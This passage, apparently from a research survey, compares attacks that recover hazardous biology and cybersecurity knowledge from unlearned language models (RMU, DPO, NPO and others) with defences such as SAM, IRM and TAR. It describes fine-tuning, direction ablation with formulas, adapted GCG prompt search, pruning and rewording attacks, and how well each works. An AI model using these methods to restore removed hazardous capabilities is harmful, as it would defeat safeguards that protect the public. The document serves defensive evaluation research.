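These are the recovered shares on WMDP-Bio:

| Attack | RMU | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 94% | 81% | 51% |
| Direction ablation | 101% | 62% | 45% |
| Adapted GCG | 70% | 58% | 47% |
| Pruning | 70% | 62% | 31% |
| Logit lens | 6% | 56% | 26% |

Four of the five attacks recovered more knowledge from models trained with RMU than from models trained with DPO, even though RMU was meant to protect models after their safety training had failed. RMU's one clear advantage over DPO was that it did far less harm to the models' other abilities.

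The logit lens is the exception. It converts the activations at an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token, which can reveal an answer that the model computes but does not output. In the original Zephyr-7B, correct answers become readable at about layer 19 of 32. RMU corrupts the activations by layer 7, so the later layers do not compute the answer and the lens cannot reveal it. An auditor who only read activations would have judged RMU the most thorough of the three methods, although all the knowledge it targeted was still recoverable.

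Łucki and colleagues pruned the unlearned models by setting to zero the weights that mattered to the unlearning but little to general ability. These made up 0.9% of the weights for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO. Removing them raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than ten points in every case. Pruning cannot add biology knowledge to a model, so the recovered knowledge must have been in the remaining weights.

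### Direction ablation, step by step

A model's activation for one token at one layer is a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. In direction ablation, the attacker tries to find the part of that vector that unlearning added and delete it while the model runs.

The first step is to run the same hazardous text through the original and unlearned models and record the activations at each layer $\ell$. The second is to average each set and subtract one average from the other:

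$$\mathbf{r}_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t\in D_f}\left[\mathbf{h}_\ell^{\text{unlearned}}(t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{t\in D_f}\left[\mathbf{h}_\ell^{\text{original}}(t)\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_\ell(t)$ is the activation for token $t$. Averaging cancels most of what is peculiar to individual words and leaves whatever unlearning did consistently. The third step scales the difference to length one, $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_\ell = \mathbf{r}_\ell / \lVert \mathbf{r}_\ell \rVert$, so that it records only a direction. Then, whenever the unlearned model answers a question, the attacker projects that direction out of the activations:

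$$\mathbf{h}_\ell' = \mathbf{h}_\ell - \left(\hat{\mathbf{r}}_\ell \cdot \mathbf{h}_\ell\right)\hat{\mathbf{r}}_\ell$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, the original model produced (3, 1), and unlearning added (0, 20). The unlearned model's activation is then (3, 21), and the added vector has direction (0, 1). Projecting out that direction gives (3, 0). This removes the added 20 and keeps the 3, but it also removes the original 1, because the projection removes everything along that direction. A real activation has thousands of other numbers to carry the meaning.

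RMU is especially vulnerable to this attack. Its forget loss pushes the activation for every hazardous token towards the same vector, $c\,\mathbf{u}$, so the average difference points largely along $\mathbf{u}$. When Łucki and colleagues examined one test question, they found that a single fragment of a hazardous word triggered the noise. From that point on, the activations at layer 7 were nearly parallel (cosine similarities above 0.8), unlike those in the original model.

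Removing $\mathbf{u}$ also does little harm to the model, because $\mathbf{u}$ is random. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, proved that in a space with this many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any given direction that represents a concept. Removing it therefore discards hardly anything the model uses. The RMU model scored 57.1% on MMLU before ablation and 57.3% after.

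The later layers, which RMU had not edited, could then work normally. Ablation at layers 5, 6 and 7, the only ones RMU trains, recovered all the knowledge. Ablation at layer 7 alone brought accuracy to 56.7%. For NPO and DPO, removing a direction at any single layer never raised accuracy above about 38%, so those methods seem to have spread their changes through more of the network.

The attack is unlikely to have copied knowledge from the original model, because a few directions are far too small to hold the answers to 1,273 questions. Two further results make this even less likely. Łucki and colleagues repeated the attack using only the unlearned model, comparing its activations on hazardous questions with those on harmless text. This raised accuracy to 54.6% for RMU, 56.1% for DPO and 49.4% for NPO, and the DPO and NPO figures were higher than in the main results. Dang, Hoang and colleagues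 (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, used cybersecurity text to find the direction for their own RMU model. Removing it raised the model's biology accuracy from 28.0% to 61.2%.

The same weakness affects at least one method outside the main studies. LUNAR changes one layer's weights almost entirely along a single direction. *Red teaming LLM unlearning* reports that an attacker with both the original and unlearned weights can remove that direction, after which the model gets a perfect score on the forget set.

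### An earlier result, and a reply from RMU's developers

The idea of using ablation against RMU came from *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024), which reports a few days' work from that summer. Arditi and Chughtai compared the released RMU model with Zephyr-7B and found that the size of the activations jumped abruptly at the point where RMU had trained them. They concluded that RMU mostly works by flooding the model with "junk" whenever a hazardous topic comes up. They estimated one junk direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, each from the last token of a handful of prompts, and removed both at every layer.

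The ablation stopped the gibberish and recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. But on one virology question that the original model had answered correctly, the ablated model replied fluently that no such thing was known. Arditi and Chughtai took the unrecovered 29% in biology as evidence of a deeper kind of unlearning beneath the gibberish. They guessed that RMU had made neurons that once carried hazardous knowledge produce noise instead, but their preliminary tests of this were inconclusive.

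The later study by Łucki and colleagues undercuts that interpretation. They measured 54.2% accuracy for the single-direction attack, a recovered share of about 70%, which matches the earlier estimate. The remaining gap on WMDP-Bio disappeared when they computed a separate direction for each layer. At least on this benchmark, the gap was due to a limitation of the first attack rather than deep unlearning.

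One of RMU's developers welcomed the findings in a comment on the post but said the method was meant for a narrower threat. The RMU paper mostly dealt with a company that lets customers fine-tune its model through an online service. The customer fine-tunes first, the company then applies unlearning, and the customer never gets access to the unlearned weights. That was why the paper covered only probing and GCG. The developer also wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning, and suggested that "circuit breaking", a term for interrupting harmful output as it forms, might be more accurate. In a later comment, the team added that they had in fact acknowledged the weakness to attackers with access to the weights in the paper, and had demonstrated it in experiments.

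The reply is fair with respect to the original claim, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to release a model's weights after unlearning. It also means that the prompt search is the attack most relevant to RMU's intended use.

### Why the usual prompt search had failed

Li and colleagues had good reason to think RMU could withstand GCG. They tested GCG on one biology and one cybersecurity question that Yi-34B, a 34-billion-parameter model, refused to answer. GCG overcame the original model's refusal in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a high-end graphics processor.

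GCG searches for a string that makes the model begin its reply with chosen words, usually words of agreement. This works on a model trained to refuse, because once such a model starts to comply, it tends to continue. Finding the right opening words would not have helped against an RMU model. When Łucki and colleagues supplied the first part of a correct answer themselves, the model still lapsed into gibberish, because the hazardous words in the question had already triggered the noise.

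The search also had poor guidance. GCG chooses which tokens to swap by calculating how each swap would affect its goal. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) analysed that calculation for RMU models and found that the injected noise made its results unreliable and uninformative. Łucki and colleagues warn that testing with standard GCG can make any noise-based method look better than it is.

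Their version instead searched for text that would make the unlearned model's activations resemble the original model's. They put this text before the question so that the noise would never start. Text optimized on just six questions raised accuracy across the whole of WMDP-Bio by 24.0 points for RMU, 21.1 for DPO and 16.5 for NPO.

A simpler experiment supports this account of how RMU works. Random changes to the spelling of the test questions had little effect on the RMU model. When Łucki and colleagues altered only the words that triggered the noise, the RMU model came within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. The RMU model had apparently learned to react to certain words, and even an ordinary question about protecting oneself from bacteria made its answer incoherent.

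However, the adapted search is less reliable than direction ablation. Dang and colleagues ran it against their own RMU model and raised accuracy only from 28.0% to 30.9%. On Adaptive RMU, a close variant that adjusts the strength of the noise to the text, the search raised accuracy from 29.4% to 43.9%. Ablation restored both models to about 64%, so the knowledge was clearly still there, and the search sometimes failed to find the words that would elicit it.

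### How few examples fine-tuning needs

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned each model on between 5 and 1,000 examples from three sources: the forget set, the retain set of harmless biology papers, and Wikipedia articles. The paper's text gives these results:

| Fine-tuning data | RMU | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 examples, forget set | 62.4% (share 94%) | 57.3% (81%) | 47.4% (51%) |
| 10 examples, retain set | 61.6% (92%) | 57.0% (80%) | 52.7% (66%) |
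| 1,000 examples, retain set | full recovery | full recovery | full recovery |

For RMU and DPO, training on ten examples of harmless biology restored about as much knowledge as training on five examples of hazardous biology, and for NPO it restored more. If the models had been relearning facts, the hazardous examples should have had a large advantage. MMLU fell by less than two points in the ten-example runs.

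The NPO and DPO figures need some caution because Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned those two models on multiple-choice questions made from the documents, but fine-tuned the RMU model on the documents themselves. Some of the gain for NPO and DPO may come from relearning how to answer multiple-choice questions, a skill their unlearning had specifically disrupted. Even then, the models would be recovering knowledge they already had, since the multiple-choice format itself contains no biology.

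*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers one explanation for why knowledge returns quickly after RMU. Activations vary a great deal along a few "principal" directions and very little along most others. The paper argues that RMU's training changes activations strongly along the principal directions, where later fine-tuning can easily reverse the changes. It proposes a variant that confines the changes to the minor directions.

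What the fine-tuning text is about also seems to matter. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on Wikipedia text, accuracy stayed well below the original model's. Fine-tuning on the retain-set papers may work so well because unlearning had also suppressed ordinary biology, as with the one-step attack of Che and colleagues.

### Six methods on a newer base model

Zephyr-7B dates from 2023, and three protected versions of it are a small sample. In 2026 a small student project tried ablation and fine-tuning on six existing public unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning. Two of the six, ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU, add a penalty meant to make the forgetting survive later training, much as NPO+IRM does.

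The project first tested whether unlearning is just refusal in another form. Comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests can yield a "refusal direction", and removing it usually makes the model comply. Only ILU-RMU had a refusal direction that could be cleanly removed. Removing it cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to zero but did not raise its WMDP-Bio accuracy, and the margin of error ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Refusal and unlearning were therefore separate mechanisms, at least in this model. The project could not properly test the other five models. Some produced text too garbled to classify as a refusal, and IDK+AP had stopped refusing harmful requests, although the original model refused 98% of them.

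The next test removed the direction that Łucki and colleagues had targeted, the average difference between the unlearned and original models on forget-set text:

| Method | Recovered share | WMDP-Bio after ablation | WMDP-Bio before ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 64% | 56.4% | 26.6% |
| ILU-RMU | 61% | 57.9% | 34.3% |
| RMU | 57% | 53.9% | 28.0% |
| IDK+AP | 19% | 42.1% | 34.9% |

The attack produced no confirmed recovery of knowledge for GradDiff or NPO-ILU. Removing random directions instead of the ones the attack targets had no significant effect, and MMLU scores stayed about the same, so the gains seem specific to the unlearning. The figures for NPO and IDK+AP are the best of 16 settings, so they may slightly overstate how well the attack works.

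RMU's 57% is well short of the 101% on Zephyr-7B. The difference may come from the base model or from a less carefully tuned attack. The student also fine-tuned the same RMU model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to biology, and recovered 92%, which suggests that the attack was the reason.

| Method | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | Recovered share | MMLU before | MMLU after |
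|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 92% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 61% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | 59% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 48% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 37% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK+AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 14% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

RMU's 41-point gain is about the clearest evidence of hidden knowledge that this kind of experiment can give. The ILU penalty seems to have helped both methods a little. GradDiff's gain is weaker evidence because its MMLU score was at chance before the fine-tuning and rose by 30 points. The training mostly repaired a broken model, and the biology knowledge returned along with everything else.

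IDK+AP resisted fine-tuning best, but its MMLU score was much lower than those of the RMU models and fell further during fine-tuning, so part of its apparent resistance may be damage to the model. The comparison used only one model per method and one fine-tuning dataset. The student also sampled RMU and ILU-RMU answers that changed after ablation and found that the model's reasoning supported its choice in fewer than half of them.

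### Does NPO unlearn more deeply?

Łucki and colleagues wrote that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning", because it was consistently more robust than RMU or DPO. They suggested that gradient ascent, from which NPO derives, might be a promising way to remove hazardous knowledge from the weights. They admitted that their NPO model had lost more general ability than they would have liked.

That loss is the obvious alternative explanation, because a damaged model does worse on everything, including biology, and an attack that merely lifts a block cannot repair it. NPO lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by six points, and RMU lowered it by one. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) also found a larger drop with NPO. Unlearning cybersecurity lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score from 58.5% to 48.0% with NPO, but only to 57.5% with RMU. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025)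 tested chemistry, which neither method had targeted, and found that the NPO models tended to decline while RMU stayed close to the original. The NPO model that Łucki and colleagues trained to unlearn biology also fell from 42.6% to 36.9% on cybersecurity questions, which its training had not targeted.

General damage could explain some of NPO's resistance, but probably not all of it. NPO kept about 82% of the original model's MMLU accuracy above chance. If it lost the same proportion of its biology accuracy to general damage, an attack could restore that accuracy to at most about 57%, rather than 64.4%. Measured against that lower maximum, fine-tuning on five examples recovered about 64% of what was available instead of 51%, which is still far below RMU's 94%. DPO's results also suggest that damage isn't the full explanation, since DPO lowered MMLU accuracy more than NPO did, yet four of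 the attacks and the logit lens recovered more from it.

So damage accounts for some of the difference, but probably not most of it. But NPO was not consistently the most robust method in the study. The logit lens recovered more from NPO than from RMU. On cybersecurity, five-example fine-tuning recovered about 74% from NPO and 71% from DPO, a difference too small to be meaningful given how little either method had removed. Ablation in that domain damaged the NPO model so badly that its MMLU score fell to chance, so the attack cannot show how much the model knew. Ablation also did some harm in biology, where MMLU fell from 52.1% to 45.6%.

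The better test of unlearning depth is whether the knowledge is still in the weights, and the evidence suggests that NPO left it there. A thousand examples from the retain set, none of them on the hazardous topics, restored all of the lost accuracy. NPO therefore failed by the standard that Łucki and colleagues set, although it did make the knowledge harder to recover with only a handful of examples.

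Even that advantage may depend on the implementation of NPO. Dang and colleagues attacked two NPO models trained with retain losses that tie the outputs to those of the original model. Łucki and colleagues' version did not tie its outputs this way. The shares below are for attacks that used biology data.

| Attack | RMU | NPO with KL retain loss | NPO with MSE retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction ablation | 99% | 94% | 91% |
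| Pruning | 81% | 77% | 77% |
| Adapted GCG | 8% | 10% | 69% |

KL and MSE both measure how far the new outputs have moved from the old. Ablation raised both NPO models above 60% accuracy, whereas Łucki and colleagues had reached only 45.1% with their NPO model. In the student project, ablation also recovered slightly more knowledge from NPO than from RMU, although the NPO model wrote incoherent text regardless of the question. NPO's resistance to ablation in the 2024 study therefore seems specific to that model, and perhaps to the way its retain loss let the rest of the network drift.

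## Does a method that resists one kind of fine-tuning resist the others?

Most of the fine-tuning attacks described so far used biology text because they were meant to recover biology knowledge. But a company might fine-tune an unlearned model to teach it mathematics or sort customer reviews, and unintentionally bring the hazardous knowledge back. Fan and colleagues tested twelve methods against both kinds of fine-tuning. Methods that resisted one kind often didn't resist the other, except those with a built-in defence against later changes to the weights.

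### In-domain and out-of-domain attacks

Every model in the comparison started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the base model that Che and colleagues used. The forget set was hazardous biology text and the retain set was Wikipedia text. Besides quantization, which changes the weights without any training, Fan and colleagues ran three attacks:

| Attack | Data | Steps | Examples per step | Total examples |
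|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain relearning | Forget-set text | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Out-of-domain fine-tuning | GSM8K (school maths), SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews) or MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 250 | 32 | 8,000 |
| Optimized prompt | The version of GCG that Łucki and colleagues adapted to unlearning | – | – | – |

Both kinds of fine-tuning used the same learning rate, but in-domain relearning weakened the unlearning more, even with a twentieth as many examples. Its results are also harder to interpret, because some of the recovered accuracy may be new learning. The standard unlearning run took 125 steps of four examples each, so an attacker with 400 examples has almost as much hazardous text as the defender used.

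The boundary between the two is not always clear. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that training on public medical articles could make an unlearned model produce harmful output again. These articles are loosely related to the forget set, but anyone can collect them without handling hazardous material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax, the way sentences are built, as a hidden cause of this kind of recovery. It proposes paraphrasing the forget set into many forms before unlearning, which consistently reduced the recovery in its experiments. If this is right, a dataset on a harmless topic could be risky because its sentences are built like those in the forget set.

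### Which families resisted which attacks

The next table covers the methods without a built-in defence.

| Family | In-domain relearning | Out-of-domain fine-tuning | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence-based (GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO) | Generally the most resistant | Can be less resistant than representation-based methods, as with NPO against RMU | Generally more resistant than representation-based methods |
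| Representation-based (RMU, RR) | Less resistant | Can be more resistant than divergence-based methods | Generally vulnerable |
| Rejection-based (DPO, IDK+AP, ELM) | DPO and ELM less resistant than divergence-based methods | DPO the most resistant in this family | ELM almost defenceless, IDK+AP almost unaffected |

DPO did not consistently keep its advantage over the other methods in its family under in-domain relearning. IDK+AP resisted the prompt attack but had much worse utility than DPO. Fan and colleagues attribute the lower utility to a loss that pushes the model too strongly toward refusing. Running DPO for a few epochs before IDK+AP preserved more of the model's abilities.

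Damage to the model probably also explains part of the divergence-based methods' success. Fan and colleagues suggest this themselves for the prompt attack, since a model that can barely write will not reveal much. On WMDP questions, their NPO model gave all four answer letters nearly identical scores and ranked meaningless tokens above them. The RMU model still scored the letters as plausible answers but ranked them in a different order.

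By a rough calculation, general damage could make NPO look 16 points more resistant than RMU on WMDP-Bio, even if NPO protected the knowledge no better. The NPO model scored 46% on MMLU and the RMU model 60%, compared with the 64% that Che and colleagues measured for the original model. NPO therefore kept about 54% of the original's accuracy above chance, and RMU about 90%. If general damage lowered biology accuracy in the same proportion, an attack that undid only the targeted unlearning would bring the NPO model to about 49% on WMDP-Bio and the RMU model to about 65%. Fine-tuning can also repair general damage, so an attack could raise accuracy above these levels.

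The in-domain ordering is not universal either. On the same base model, Che and colleagues recovered a larger share from GradDiff than from RMU.

The reversal under out-of-domain fine-tuning is harder to explain. One possibility is that RMU's noise appears only when the text is hazardous, so training on school maths does little to remove it. NPO disrupts ordinary text too, so training that restores fluency might also undo some of the unlearning. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and two other comparisons found the opposite order.

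One study comes from the same laboratory at Michigan State University. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on six unrelated tasks. WMDP-Bio accuracy rose from 32% to an average of 58% for RMU, close to the original model's 64%, but only from 48% to 53% for NPO. The other is the student project on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where training on GSM8K also recovered much more from RMU than from NPO. Whether RMU or NPO better resists unrelated training therefore seems to depend more on the particular models and settings than on the method family.

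### How SAM and IRM are meant to help

SAM stands for sharpness-aware minimization. Ordinary unlearning stops at weights where the forget loss is low, but the loss may rise steeply all around that point, so that a few steps of fine-tuning are enough to undo the forgetting. SAM favours a low region that is also flat, by minimizing the loss at the worst nearby point:

$$\min_\theta \left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho} \ell_f(\theta+\delta; D_f)\right] + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

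Here $\delta$ is a change to the weights and $\rho$ limits its size. Finding the worst change would take too much computation, so each training step approximates it. The algorithm moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The temporary move is like a small relearning attack, since relearning also changes the weights in ways that raise the forget loss. SAM should therefore help most against attacks that use forget-set text.

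IRM, or invariant risk minimization, comes from work on training one model that is simultaneously optimal for several datasets. Wang and colleagues adapted it to unlearning under the name ILU, and the NPO+IRM method in the twelve-method comparison is ILU applied to NPO. With a single unrelated dataset $D$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_u(\theta) + \gamma\left\lVert \nabla_w\, \ell(w\circ\theta; D)\Big|_{w=1}\right\rVert_2^2$$

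The first term, $\ell_u$, is the whole unlearning objective, including its retain loss. In the second, $w$ is a single number that multiplies the model's output, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient at $w=1$ measures how much the loss on $D$ would change if the output were scaled slightly up or down. When the penalty pushes this gradient towards zero, further training on $D$ can gain little from rescaling the output. A single number is a crude substitute for billions of weights, but it means the penalty takes little compute.

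Wang and colleagues found that GSM8K alone was enough for $D$. Using three datasets gave no added benefit, perhaps because the unlearning then had to be compatible with all three. The forget set worked less well because the penalty conflicted with the goal of doing badly on that text. The penalty also needed careful tuning, since values above about 0.1 could weaken the forgetting and 0.05 could be too weak to protect it.

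They tried to explain the benefit by comparing the directions in which training moved the weights. When they fine-tuned an ordinary NPO model, its weights moved partly back against the direction of unlearning, with a cosine similarity of −0.41. With the IRM penalty, the weights moved almost at right angles to that direction (0.09), which fits the idea that later training does not undo the unlearning. But they also compared each movement with the direction in which fine-tuning moves the original model, and took similarity as a sign that the old knowledge was returning. Here the IRM version scored higher, at 0.36 against 0.16, so the geometric evidence is mixed and much less persuasive than the accuracy results.

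### What the defences achieved

Fan and colleagues found that NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM and TAR consistently improved resistance to both kinds of fine-tuning and greatly improved resistance to the optimized prompt. Wang and colleagues report WMDP-Bio error rates for SAM and IRM on Zephyr-7B, which are converted here to accuracy. Their relearning attack made one pass through 60 forget-set examples.

| Method | Before attack | After in-domain relearning | Recovered share | Average during out-of-domain fine-tuning | Recovered share |
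|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64% | – | – | 63% | – |
| NPO | 48% | 63% | 94% | 53% | 31% |
| NPO+SAM | 44% | 46% | 10% | – | – |
| NPO+IRM | 44% | 50% | 30% | 44% | 0% |
| RMU | 32% | 64% | 100% | 58% | 81% |
| RMU+SAM | 34% | 40% | 20% | – | – |
| RMU+IRM | 32% | 46% | 44% | 35% | 9% |

NPO is the clearest example of resistance that does not carry over. Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks recovered less than a third of the biology accuracy NPO had removed, but fine-tuning on 60 forget-set examples recovered nearly all of it. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain this, because it lost only 1.5 points on MMLU. However, NPO had removed only half as much biology accuracy as RMU, so the fractions recovered are less precise.

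Each defence did best against the attack it most resembles. SAM protected best against relearning, and IRM almost eliminated the recovery of unlearned knowledge through fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. IRM also helped against relearning, although its training used only school maths. Wang and colleagues consider this protection more general than SAM's, which relies on an assumption about how the attacker will change the weights.

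The out-of-domain figures average the accuracy measured a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and at the end. If accuracy was still rising, the average understates the attacker's final accuracy. The average also obscures how quickly RMU failed. RMU's average can approach the original model's only if most of the knowledge returned early.

Unrelated training had an even more striking effect on *MUSE*, where an NPO model had unlearned BBC news articles. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles about what a word in a sentence refers to. Its score for reproducing the articles word for word rose from 2.5 to 57.3, close to the original model's 58.4. The version with IRM stayed at zero. After the same training, the NPO model scored 65.0 on answering questions about the news and the version with IRM scored 48.7, so IRM suppressed the wording of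 the articles better than their content.

The twelve-method comparison may favor NPO+IRM, because Fan and colleagues used GSM8K both to train it and as one of the three out-of-domain attacks. The advantage is probably small. When Wang and colleagues tested the same combination on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WMDP-Bio accuracy averaged 30% during GSM8K training and between 28% and 31% on the five other tasks.

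### TAR and the exception of RMU+LAT

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model against worst-case changes to its activations instead of its weights. During unlearning, an adversary perturbs the hidden activations, within a fixed limit, to bring back the unwanted behaviour, and training suppresses the behaviour despite the perturbation. This might help the model withstand fine-tuning better, because fine-tuning also alters what the layers produce.

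In tests by Fan and colleagues, RMU+LAT did not consistently resist fine-tuning or prompts better than RMU. They argue that LAT provides only "local robustness", meaning protection close to the points attacked during training. They compare it to adversarial logit pairing, a defence for image classifiers that other researchers found to leave a bumpy loss surface and give little real protection. Their plots of the forget loss fit this explanation, since they are much smoother for TAR than for RMU+LAT, but each plot shows only a small slice of a space with eight billion dimensions.

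Che and colleagues had also found no benefit from adding LAT to RMU. The two results are not fully independent, because Fan and colleagues reused the earlier study's settings for several methods. Wang and colleagues combined LAT with NPO instead, and got a small improvement. Their results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where all four methods use NPO's forget loss, are as follows:

| Method | WMDP-Bio before attack | Average during out-of-domain fine-tuning | Recovered share | MMLU before attack | Time to unlearn |
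|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72% | 71% | – | 62.4% | – |
| NPO | 27% | 39% | 27% | 56.8% | 15 minutes |
| LAT | 28% | 36% | 18% | 57.8% | 21 minutes |
| TAR | 28% | 30% | 5% | 58.6% | 124 hours |
| NPO+IRM | 27% | 30% | 7% | 57.7% | 2 hours |

TAR and NPO+IRM were equally resistant, but TAR took about 63 times as long because it simulates attacks. The IRM penalty made NPO about eight times slower, but NPO+IRM was still much faster than TAR.

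In this table TAR also appears to leave a usable model, unlike in Che and colleagues' study, possibly because the forget loss is different. But MMLU alone isn't enough to tell whether the model still writes well, and Fan and colleagues report that TAR did much worse than RMU on tasks where a model has to write its answer.

The fine-tuning results suggest that unlearning caused damage that MMLU did not detect. After training on GSM8K, all four unlearned models solved between 55% and 57% of the maths problems. The paper prints the original model's score as 0.75 in a column of percentages, almost certainly meaning 75%. If so, unlearning lowered every model's maths score by nearly 20 points, including the two that best resisted attack. The error also lowers the original model's average across the six tasks to 75%, which makes the unlearned models, at around 86%, appear about ten points better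 at learning new tasks. The corrected average would be about 87%, which means the unlearned models were slightly worse.

### What an overall rank hides

Fan and colleagues combine the attacks into one measure of robustness. For each attack, they calculate how much a method's unlearning declined, rank the twelve methods by that decline, and average the ranks. With $A$ attacks, the overall rank of method $m$ is

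$$R(m) = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A} \operatorname{rank}_a\left(\text{accuracy after attack } a - \text{accuracy after unlearning}\right)$$

Averaging ranks instead of increases in accuracy prevents a single powerful attack from deciding the result. But ranks don't show the size of the gaps, so two methods one place apart may differ by half a point or by thirty points.

Ranking by decline also gives some methods a good rank for the wrong reasons. A model that can no longer answer questions cannot decline much under a prompt attack, so it ranks well despite being broken. A method that removed little knowledge also ranks well, because an attack can restore only a little. In the Zephyr-7B results, relearning raised accuracy by 15 points for NPO and 14 points for RMU+IRM, so the two rank next to each other. Yet NPO returned almost to the original model's accuracy, while RMU+IRM ended 18 points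 below it. The share of lost accuracy that the attack recovered distinguishes the two methods, at 94% for NPO and 44% for RMU+IRM.

Other single rankings have the same problem. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a software platform for testing unlearning, compared eight methods on ten metrics and ranked SimNPO first, but warned that its ranking procedure had limitations. Fan and colleagues also rated SimNPO the best divergence-based method for combined forgetting and utility, measured before any attack. Neither result shows how well SimNPO would resist a particular attacker, and someone choosing a method for an open-weight release needs separate results for each attack.

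### Which kind of fine-tuning predicts prompt attacks?

Che and colleagues had proposed using fine-tuning to test for weaknesses to prompts. Fan and colleagues found that methods which resisted in-domain relearning also tended to resist the optimized prompt, but that resistance to out-of-domain fine-tuning predicted this less well. They explain that in-domain relearning and the prompt attack both optimize directly against forget-set material, with relearning adjusting the weights and the attack adjusting the prompt. Out-of-domain fine-tuning doesn't optimize against that material, so any recovery is a side effect.

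The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. The comparison has twelve models and one prompt attack, and much of the correlation could come from damaged models that perform badly under both attacks. Łucki and colleagues also designed that prompt attack with RMU's noise in mind, so it may exaggerate the weakness of representation-based methods.

Che and colleagues found nearly the reverse: fine-tuning on Wikipedia text tracked their prompt results more closely than fine-tuning on biology papers did. Their Wikipedia attack was short and mild, whereas Fan and colleagues trained for 250 steps on specialized tasks, so the "out-of-domain" attacks in the two studies disturb the model by quite different amounts. Until someone varies the training data and the length of training separately, neither kind of fine-tuning can replace testing with prompts.

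## How much can prompts alone recover?

Most people who use a language model can only prompt it; they can't fine-tune its weights or edit its activations. So if a company unlearns hazardous or private knowledge and keeps the weights to itself, prompts are the attack it has to worry about. Results from earlier comparisons vary. In Che and colleagues' study, the best prompts added between one and 14 points on WMDP-Bio. The adapted search by Łucki and colleagues, which Fan and colleagues also used, raised an RMU model's score by 24 points, but it needed access to the weights. Studies of prompts that anyone could write have reported recovery from almost none to 93%, and much of that range comes from differences in how researchers counted success.

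### Asking the same question differently

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, November 2024) was an early attempt to recover unlearned knowledge with prompts alone. It tested Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct models unlearned with RMU or with LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent. Doshi and Stickland translated the test questions, removed the jargon, turned them into poems or conversations, added filler text, or put five answered questions on another subject before them. These changes raised accuracy by as much as 1,750%.

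That figure comes from a Llama model that had unlearned cybersecurity with LLMU. Its accuracy rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, still below the 25% expected from random guessing. A model that scores 1% on a four-option test is mostly failing to answer, and Doshi and Stickland counted every non-answer as wrong. The scoring method made a large difference for the RMU version of Zephyr. Rewording doubled its WMDP-Bio accuracy from 14.6% to 29.3%, but Łucki and colleagues measured 29.9% for the same released model without any attack, because they took the most probable letter as its answer. The rewording probably just made the model print a letter more often.

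One of the large gains does look like recovered knowledge. After LLMU, translating the questions raised the Llama model's WMDP-Bio accuracy from 3.0% to 37.4%. The model answered about three-quarters of the translated questions and got nearly half of those right. The original model scored 71.0%, so translation left most of the knowledge unrecovered.

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They tested the same eight methods as Che and colleagues, and scored answers both from the text the model printed and from its logits, the raw scores for each possible next token. For the logit score, they took whichever of A, B, C and D scored highest as the model's answer. The table shows logit accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WMDP-Bio, along with accuracy on tinyMMLU, a 100-question version of MMLU.

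| Method | Plain question | Best of ten rewordings | Gain in points | tinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5% | 54.7% | 22.2 | 58.1% |
| TAR | 27.1% | 31.0% | 3.9 | 49.6% |
| PB&J | 32.3% | 35.2% | 2.9 | 61.2% |
| RMU | 27.3% | 29.9% | 2.5 | 53.3% |
| RMU+LAT | 30.0% | 31.7% | 1.7 | 50.1% |
| RepNoise | 25.3% | 26.8% | 1.5 | 37.2% |
| GradDiff | 27.4% | 28.8% | 1.4 | 45.6% |
| RR | 32.4% | 32.7% | 0.2 | 58.5% |

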